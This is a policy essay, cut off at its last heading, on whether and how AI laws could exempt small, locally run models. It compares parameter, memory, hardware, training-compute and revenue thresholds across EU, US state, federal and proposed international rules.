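# Exempting small, locally run AI models from oversight: where the line could sit and why it is disputed

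## What a small-model exemption is and whom it would free

A small-model exemption is a provision in an existing or proposed AI law that frees models below some limit from duties that apply to larger or more capable ones. These duties are recent. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given date), which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in the US Congress, each of which would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

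These laws and bills put their heaviest duties on a small number of models. The usual justification is proportionality. *California SB 53* (2025) expects frontier developers to take a level of care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If that is the principle, very few duties should apply to a model that hardly anyone could use to do serious damage. One proposed exemption would cover any model that a person can run on a home computer. Its supporters stress privacy and independence from large companies, while its critics doubt that such models will stay harmless for long.

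### From weights to a home computer

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights are also called parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion of them. During training, a developer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

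Developers and regulators measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, makes this mistake when it describes the laws' thresholds as operations "per second". Producing a single answer takes far less computation than training the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually does too. A model that needed a data centre to train can therefore run on a laptop and be fine-tuned on a desktop.

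A local model runs on hardware the user controls, without sending requests to a provider. To run one, the user needs the file containing the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Which models a computer can run depends mostly on its memory, because the weights have to fit. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes 35 GB.

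| Parameters | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 203 GB |

A high-end gaming graphics card has roughly 24 to 32 GB of memory. A 32B model at 4 bits fits on one. A 70B model is slightly too large, but fits in a desktop with 64 GB of ordinary memory. A 405B model needs a machine with far more memory than most households would buy. The figures in the table are minimums, since the software also needs memory for the conversation in progress.

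The weights don't all have to sit on the graphics card, either. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of local AI and its governance, describes a design called mixture-of-experts, in which a model activates only some of its parameters for any given input. Software can then keep a fraction of the model in expensive graphics memory and the rest in much cheaper ordinary memory. The file is no smaller, but each word of output takes less computation. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore make quite different demands on a home computer, which is a problem for a rule that counts only parameters.

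### Four things "small" can mean

People may call a model small because it has few parameters, took little compute to train, can't do very much, or comes from a small company. The debate over exemptions mixes these meanings, though each involves a different reason for an exemption.

Parameter count largely determines where a model can run. This sense of "small" is closest to the proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to regulate "large" models and leave "small" ones alone. Training compute matters because it roughly tracks ability and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American thresholds of 10^26 both use it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, so a high enough threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers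 without naming them.

Weak capability is the meaning of "small" most directly related to danger, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The developer's size has little to do with danger. Exemptions based on it are meant to spare firms that lack the staff to comply.

California's governor requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after vetoing an earlier AI bill. The report advises lawmakers to choose what to measure based on their aim. To protect start-ups, they can count employees or revenue; to prevent misuse, they should look at test results for the relevant abilities. That seems right, and it means that an argument for sparing start-ups doesn't support an exemption based on memory.

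Alibaba's QwQ-32B is small by parameter count, but not by capability or the size of its developer. It has 32 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it takes about 16 GB of memory and runs on a good gaming computer. Bommasani and colleagues list it among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in China. An exemption for models under 70 billion parameters would have freed QwQ-32B, but it would have been covered under a capability limit set to catch that month's frontier models or a limit on the developer's revenue.

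DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, can fairly be called small by training cost and large by the memory it needs. CSIS calls it a "cost-efficient mini model" because of its purported training cost of $6 million, though CSIS adds that the full cost of the work leading up to it seems to have been much higher. *AI Goes Off the Grid* calls it large because it has to run on multiple servers in a data centre.

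Bommasani and colleagues distrust exemptions based on the size of the developer because DeepSeek, a small company, produced an influential and potentially risky model. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also count as small by head count. Revenue thresholds have a similar weakness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, points out that under a test of revenue alone, a laboratory with plenty of capital and nothing to sell could train frontier models without having any duties under the law. The next federal bill dropped the revenue floor from its lowest tier of duties.

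### The developer, the host and the person at the keyboard

An exemption also has to free somebody in particular, and the three candidates have very different amounts at stake.

Most of the duties fall on the developer. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks and reducing them. Many also require developers to report incidents. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would go further by requiring a license to release an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would also have required a way to shut a model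 down completely. This provoked a dispute about open-source development, since a developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer.

The host is the website from which people download a model's weights; Hugging Face is the best known. An exemption written for developers may not cover the host. From January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) forbids such a site to knowingly offer a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures required by state law in its output. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The Act defines both the hosting site and the generative system without any size limit. If a legislature exempted only the developers of small models, the host would still have a duty of this kind, and a cautious host might take the small models down.

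The person running the model has the least to gain on paper from an exemption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as CSIS describes them, impose obligations only on developers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers, with light transparency duties for people who fine-tune the models. None of these rules impose duties on someone who just downloads a model and asks it questions. But that person could lose their supply of models if developers stop publishing weights because they can't meet duties that assume control over every copy.

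The same lack of control worries people on the other side. A cloud provider can watch for misuse, refuse requests and fix a fault for everyone at once. *AI Goes Off the Grid* argues that a local model leaves no provider to do this, so rules that work through a provider have no one to apply to. Exempting the developer of a small local model therefore matters more than exempting a cloud service of the same ability, because the developer's work before release may be the only check.

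A user can also easily become a developer. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the result. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites work in which researchers retrained a model with 100 examples in an hour on one consumer graphics card. Under a definition like Ball's, a hobbyist who did the same would legally be a developer, and would need an exemption if developers' duties applied with no minimum threshold.

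Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes that obligations should follow what each actor knows and controls. On that view, it is fair to expect a developer to test a model before release and a host to pay attention to what it knowingly distributes, but neither should have to monitor what strangers do with their copies. The proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before anyone has these duties.

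### Four legal forms

The simplest form of exemption is a threshold that leaves the model outside the law. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value, so that those above it get more scrutiny than those below. Such rules are common outside AI; American labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Someone who trains a smaller model doesn't have to file or prove anything under the Act.

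A carve-out keeps the model within the law but lifts specific duties. The EU AI Act, for example, relieves providers of free and open-source models of some documentation duties but still requires them to have a copyright policy, and it withdraws the relief if the model poses systemic risk. Carve-outs often depend on something other than size. Slater reports that when California revised its law requiring operating systems to pass on users' age ranges, legislators exempted anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three unnamed sources who said the White House's policy for voluntary vetting of advanced models would not apply to open-weight models. That would exempt both a 405B and a 7B open-weight model, but not a small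 model whose weights the developer kept private.

A small-model exemption could work as a presumption, a default that evidence can overturn. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has the high-impact capabilities that mark systemic risk, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An exemption could similarly treat a model under some size as harmless until the regulator showed otherwise. This would deal with unexpectedly harmful small models better than a fixed threshold, but it would give developers less certainty, because a model they released as exempt could later lose that status.

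An exemption can also depend on the developer certifying the model. An early draft of SB 1047 offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could certify that they had reasonably ruled out hazardous capabilities in a model. To avoid duties that consist largely of testing, a developer would first have to test the model thoroughly, at a cost that a company can afford but a volunteer probably can't.

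Choosing among these forms mostly means deciding who bears the uncertainty about whether a model is safe. A threshold leaves it with the public, because nobody examines the exempt models. A certificate puts it on the developer, and a presumption puts it on whichever side has to produce the evidence.

### Covering the harmless, missing the dangerous

Any of these forms will misclassify some models, because risk mostly varies by degree, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, while a legal threshold is either crossed or not. A low threshold burdens students, volunteers and small firms whose models are harmless, while a high one exempts some dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom gave the second problem as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered. For example, Evo, a genome model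 with 7 billion parameters, can generate new DNA and protein sequences on a high-end desktop, according to *AI Goes Off the Grid*. That alone does not make Evo dangerous, but its size is almost no help in judging whether it is.

The FRONTIER Act's July text requires the responsible official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of advances in efficiency. But the official may only raise the thresholds, and better algorithms are a reason to lower them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months, which would mean that after two years a developer could reach the same ability with about a sixth of the compute. Under the July text, the official could raise a threshold that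 covered too many models, but only Congress could lower one that had come to miss dangerous ones. The bill's sponsors have since revised it.

One of the two mistakes is also easier to undo. A regulator who finds that a rule burdens harmless models can relax it, although some developers will have abandoned their projects by then. Published weights are much harder to take back. When Hugging Face removed a model that someone had fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan, people could still download it elsewhere.

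## Drawing the line by the hardware a model needs

Vitalik Buterin set out the hardware version of the exemption in a post on X in May 2024. He called superintelligent AI very risky and opposed rushing into it. But he thought open models on consumer hardware carried a much lower risk of catastrophe than corporate or military AI, and he valued them as a hedge against a few central servers mediating most human thought. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* (2024), he found it reasonable in principle to exempt "small" AI models and regulate "large" ones. He put a 405B model beyond consumer hardware and a 70B model within it. He based the latter on running 70B models himself, which CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding* also reports.

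The two sizes match models in Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta had released the 70B version a month earlier and was still training the 405B one. Even the 70B model has to be quantised to fit on an ordinary desktop.

Buterin worried that many proposals would eventually put everything in the "large" category. That could happen if a law fixes the meaning of "large" while home computers, and the models people run on them, keep improving. So far the American laws have erred in the other direction. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, and Meta trained the 405B model with about 4 × 10^25, so a model that Buterin counted as large is small under those laws. His worry applies much more to some of the proposed international agreements.

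Buterin's later comments have been more about switching hardware off than about sorting models. On 17 December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, and *Vitalik* (energys@Brenda, 2026) quotes part of Buterin's reply. Buterin wrote that slowing down is good and that a moratorium would open a discussion about separating enormous clusters from consumer hardware. But he also argued that companies could easily get around a moratorium, and that it would be more useful to have a "pause button" that could cut available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a more critical moment. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* presents the reply as a disagreement with Sanders, although Buterin also partly agreed with him. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill in March 2026, according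 to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

Buterin had also proposed the pause button before. Windows Central quotes an earlier essay in which he gave the same percentages for a "critical period". A 90% cut in the world's computing power could spare home computers only if they hold less than 10% of it, and a 99% cut only if they hold less than 1%. Both of his proposals therefore need a workable definition of consumer hardware.

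### What "consumer hardware" could mean in a rule

A legislature would have to pick something to measure, because a court couldn't apply "I can run it" as a definition. The obvious candidates are memory, speed, price and the number of chips.

A memory limit is closest to what Buterin had in mind. A rule could exempt any model whose weights take up less than 32 GB, the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090. A limit tied to gaming cards would rise slowly, since Nvidia's best ones had 24 GB in both 2020 and 2022. Memory in whole computers has grown faster. In March 2025, ten months after Buterin's post, Apple began selling a desktop with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use, for about $9,500. A 405B model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits easily. That model now counts as "small" if a $9,500 desktop counts as a consumer product.

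Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, moves the line without any new hardware. A user with 32 GB of memory can fit the weights of a 16B model at 16 bits or a 64B model at 4 bits. Volunteers often quantise a model after its developer releases it. If the exemption covered any model a home computer can run, a stranger could therefore make a regulated model exempt months after its release, with little loss of ability. Legislators could count the weights at the precision in which the developer published them, but developers would then have a reason to publish at 4 bits, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Counting parameters instead would avoid this particular problem, because quantisation doesn't change their number.

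A memory rule also needs a minimum speed, because software can run a model whose weights don't fit in memory by reading them from a disk. The computer has to read all of a conventional model's weights once to produce each word or piece of a word. Ordinary desktop memory delivers roughly 90 GB per second, so a 70B model at 4 bits, which has 35 GB of weights, produces at most two or three words per second. A fast disk delivers about 7 GB per second, so each word takes five seconds.

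The speed a model needs depends on its use. A patient person can hold a conversation at two or three words per second. But *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), a guide to running models privately, describes a shift at the start of 2026 from chatbots to agents, which spend a long time reasoning and use hundreds of tools for a task. An agent generating 100,000 words of reasoning would need about 11 hours at that speed. A legislature that based its minimum speed on conversation would exempt models that run too slowly at home to be useful agents but fast enough on a rented server.

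A limit could use the chip's arithmetic speed instead, but gaming cards have improved faster in speed than in memory. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic roughly tripled, by Nvidia's specifications, while memory grew by a third. The best gaming cards of 2025 would have exceeded a speed limit set comfortably above every gaming card of 2020.

A rule might exempt models that run on equipment costing under $3,000, which seems fairer because price tracks what people can afford. But every year $3,000 buys more computation, though not always more memory, and second-hand data-centre chips fall below that price as companies replace them. Regulators would also have to choose between list prices and shop prices, because shops often sell scarce cards well above the list price.

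Counting chips is simple, but people can run one model across several computers. Software can split the model's layers so that each computer holds part of the weights and passes its results to the next. Four desktops with 64 GB of memory each can together hold a 405B-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, with some room to spare. If a rule is applied to each computer separately, none of the four counts as running a large model. If their hardware is added together, the rule has to define how far apart the computers can be, and how many owners they can have, and still count as one machine.

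Under any of these definitions, legislators have to choose between a fixed line and one that moves as hardware improves. They could name a reference machine, such as a desktop with 64 GB of memory and one 32 GB card, and exempt models that produce a minimum number of words per second on it. If the reference machine never changes, the exemption gradually stops covering the computers people own, which is close to what Buterin feared. If an agency updates it every year, the exemption expands with the market whether or not the newly exempt models are safe. Models that fit on a gaming card trail frontier models by roughly 6 to 12 months, so a moving line would exempt models with most of the capabilities that frontier models had about a year earlier. I expect most supporters to want the moving line, which is harder to defend on grounds of risk.

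### Treaty limits on training and clusters

Proposals for international agreements on AI limit how much computation goes into training a model and how many chips an owner may gather in one place, but they mostly ignore the hardware needed to run the trained model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found numerical thresholds in four.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre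 chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The other three proposals are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" of their own. The table gives their limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them.

| Proposal | Training: licence or monitoring from | Training: banned above | Hardware: licence or monitoring from | Hardware: banned above |
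|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none listed |
| Al Ramiah | none listed | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| Miotti | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

Miotti's and Aguirre's training limits are a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Their hardware limits start at about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively, so neither set of limits would affect anything a person could do with computers at home. But Miotti's plan also requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no minimum amount of computation. Depending on how a regulator read "increase", this requirement could apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a single card, even though MIRI's much lower limits would not.

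Under MIRI's agreement, an individual could keep using existing models, own a fairly powerful machine, and train anything below 10^22 operations without asking permission. MIRI says it set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so MIRI set the upper threshold below the current frontier, at a level where a training run costs around a million dollars.

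That level would still cut off the supply of new local models. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 operations to train gpt-oss-120B. At 4 bits, its weights take about 60 GB, so it can run on a well-equipped desktop. Owners could keep their copies, but no developer could train a successor on the same scale. A model that runs at home would count as large, as Buterin feared.

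The agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third of the size each year, and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues call that "certainly not morally desirable" and doubt that it is even possible, so they propose banning research into better training methods instead. Individuals could keep their computers but could not use them to work on some kinds of algorithm.

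Hardware becomes difficult to find well before the limit is low enough to cover gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody is hiding them, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. At 1,000, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. MIRI concedes that its own limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. Both consider it more promising to track new chips from the factory, which is feasible for data-centre chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, and warn that better hardware and methods for training over slow connections will shift more AI work onto those cards.

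### What a gaming card could train

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations. That is about 10^15 operations per second per chip, which matches Nvidia's figure for the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's equivalent figure for the RTX 5090, a gaming card, is about 2.1 × 10^14, so one H100 is as fast as 4.7 RTX 5090s, and 16 are as fast as about 76. The times below are each threshold divided by the combined speed of the cards.

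| RTX 5090 cards | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 151 years |
| 8 | 69 days | 19 years |
| 75 | 7 days | 2 years |

These figures are best cases. Training runs often achieve less than half of a chip's peak speed, which would more than double every figure, and slow connections between gaming cards add further time. Standard training methods also need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one 32 GB card can fully train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. However, a faster, less precise mode of arithmetic on the RTX 5090 would halve the times and reduce the number of cards needed to match 16 H100s to about 38.

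A single gaming card will not breach MIRI's lower threshold by accident, but eight cards, which a keen hobbyist or small university group might own, could do so in a few months. If gaming cards count towards the cluster limit by speed, 75 of them would fall just within it. They would cost about $150,000 at list price and draw about 43 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 35 American homes. A small business could run that many cards, but nobody is likely to do so at home.

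Algorithmic progress reduces the hardware a model needs faster than new cards do. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for three years, about 0.6 of an H100, or three RTX 5090s, could do the work of 16 H100s today. A commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence, and one card could perform that many in under six days. No good evidence supports a figure that low, but the commenter sensibly concludes that a plan should not depend on a limit at that level because no one could enforce it.

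Fine-tuning takes very little computation by this measure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of data. Fine-tuning a 32B model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, one five-thousandth of MIRI's lower threshold. The agreement separately bans further training of existing models, starting at 10^23 operations.

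### Why these limits don't reach a downloaded model

A limit on training applies to work that is finished before anyone downloads the weights. The developer has already performed the 10^24 or 10^25 operations, and the user doesn't have to repeat them. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each word. For a 32B model, that is about 64 billion operations, which a gaming card's processor can do in a tiny fraction of a second. At 50 words per second, the owner would have to run the model continuously for about 99 years to use 10^22 operations, and none of them would count as training.

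Limits on clusters apply to running models as well as training them, because they cover the chips regardless of use. They matter to a company that serves millions of users, but a person with one card is at about 1% of the strictest limit in the table.

Scher and colleagues accept this gap, so they want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures than the ones they propose.

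## Drawing the line by training compute, cost or revenue

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute thresholds to determine which developers have duties before they publish a model. These thresholds can't stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded. The three state thresholds are far above the compute used to train any model that runs on an ordinary home computer. The EU has two thresholds. Even some tiny models exceed the lower one, and the best local models are approaching the higher one, which carries much heavier duties.

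### Why lawmakers count operations

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily check whether a model meets this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of the necessary abilities isn't feasible, so they use training compute to sort most cases. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can work out fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability and says it may take test results into account later.

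A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can later compare that figure with the data centre's records of which chips ran and for how long.

For a conventional language model, the estimate is the same rule of thumb that gave the cost of fine-tuning:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

About two of the six operations process the token, as they do when someone runs the finished model, and the other four calculate how to change each parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters, that gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

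The same formula gives the amount of data a model needs to reach a threshold. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. In 2023 that would have been far more than usual for such a small model, since Meta trained the 7B Llama 2 on 2 trillion. But Alibaba trained even its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights at 4 bits |
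|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.3 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 336 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 35 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 16 GB |
| Hypothetical 70B model | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 203 GB |

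Ranking models by training compute gives a very different order from ranking them by memory. DeepSeek-V3 took about half as much compute as Qwen3-32B but needs about 20 times as much memory. It is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and only the active parameters add to the compute. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give a figure 18 times too high and wrongly place the model above the EU's second line. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for each token.

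Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 200 days to perform the operations in Qwen3-32B's training. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

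Outsiders have a harder time than developers checking training compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. For a closed model, outsiders usually know neither number. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it reviews the state's definitions, including whether they are simple, whether developers can apply them early, and whether someone other than the developer can verify them. Compute does well on the first two criteria but only moderately on the third.

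The total also depends on what counts as training. For its first line, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For its second, it counts nearly all the computation that improved the model, including generating artificial training data. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments or the generation of data that is publicly accessible. A developer near the second line could therefore lower its official total by publishing its artificial data, without changing what the model can do.

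### The EU's two lines

The first line is 10^23 FLOP. If a model exceeds it and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, the European Commission takes that as a sign that it is a general-purpose model. Its provider then has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Providers of open-source models get some relief.)

The figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model still counts if it falls below the line. A smaller model can also be over the line when a larger one is under it. The Commission's list of anonymous examples includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the line, and one with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over it because it had far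 more training data.

The second line is 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine providers that breach either set of duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its guidelines, that power starts on 2 August 2026.

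Qwen3-32B's estimated training compute is about 70% of the second line, and the model would still be under the line if that estimate were 30% too low. A 32B model would cross the line at about 52 trillion training tokens and a 70B model at about 24 trillion. If a 70B model, which Vitalik Buterin counted as small, were trained on as much data as Alibaba used for Qwen3, its provider would face the EU's heaviest duties unless it successfully contested the presumption.

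None of this applies to a person who uses the model at home. Article 2(10) of the AI Act excludes the obligations of individuals who use an AI system purely for personal, non-professional activity. This is the closest thing in existing law to an exemption for home use, and it has no size limit, so it covers someone who runs the 405B model to plan a holiday. But the exclusion depends on the activity, so a freelance translator who runs a 1B model for paying clients can't rely on it. The Act's duties for ordinary users are light, though. The exclusion also protects only users. A hobbyist who trains a general-purpose model and publishes it in the EU can be a provider, even if the project is small.

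### The American line at 10^26

The American figure began as a stopgap in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on certain powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the order contained two complementary definitions of those models. One described them in words, and the other covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could write technical criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the line at 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

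The higher figure is still in use, and CSIS calls it the reference point for most of the state bills. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), uses it, as do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The lower threshold for biological models was dropped, even though specialised models are the kind most likely to be dangerous at low compute.

All three laws have two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", with duties such as publishing a report when it releases the model and telling the state about serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer", and only this group has to write and publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. FPF's comparison of the definitions shows that the revenue test applies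 only to the upper tier, although CSIS treats it as a condition for being covered at all. A start-up with no revenue therefore has some duties if it trains a large enough model.

The laws differ more in their requirements than in which developers they cover. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois will also require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups.

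No model in the table above reaches 10^26. Qwen3-32B used about 7% of that compute and would need about 520 trillion training tokens to cross the line, more than 14 times what Alibaba used. CSIS cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch relies on what developers disclose and the leading ones disclose little. Even so, the American laws already exempt practically every local model, although they don't mention local models specifically.

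### What the federal proposals would cover

The federal proposals of mid-2026 kept the 10^26 line and experimented with money.

| Law or proposal | Some duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 10^26, and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | 10^26, and revenue above $50 million | 10^26, and revenue above $500 million |
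| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 | 10^26, and over three years: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the $500 million figure for the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how developers build models. FPF names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the most likely to lose force. Those laws cover frontier developers with no revenue, but the draft didn't, so such developers could have ended up with fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing.

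The July FRONTIER Act added a third tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to pay a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage risk. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two further proposals. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in all three but give no compute or revenue figure for any of them. Those powers would make where the line sits matter more. A developer just over California's threshold has to publish documents, while under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer of a covered model would need a license to release it. Since nobody can recall published weights, an official would have good reason to be stricter with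 an open-weight model than with one on a company's servers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let the federal testing centre require companies to follow limits on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Computing power is an obvious input to limit, so the government could end up rationing it, as in the treaty proposals. The state laws use compute only to determine who has duties. Rationing compute for frontier training wouldn't directly restrict home computers, but it could slow the supply of large models from which developers make small ones.

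### Training cost as a threshold

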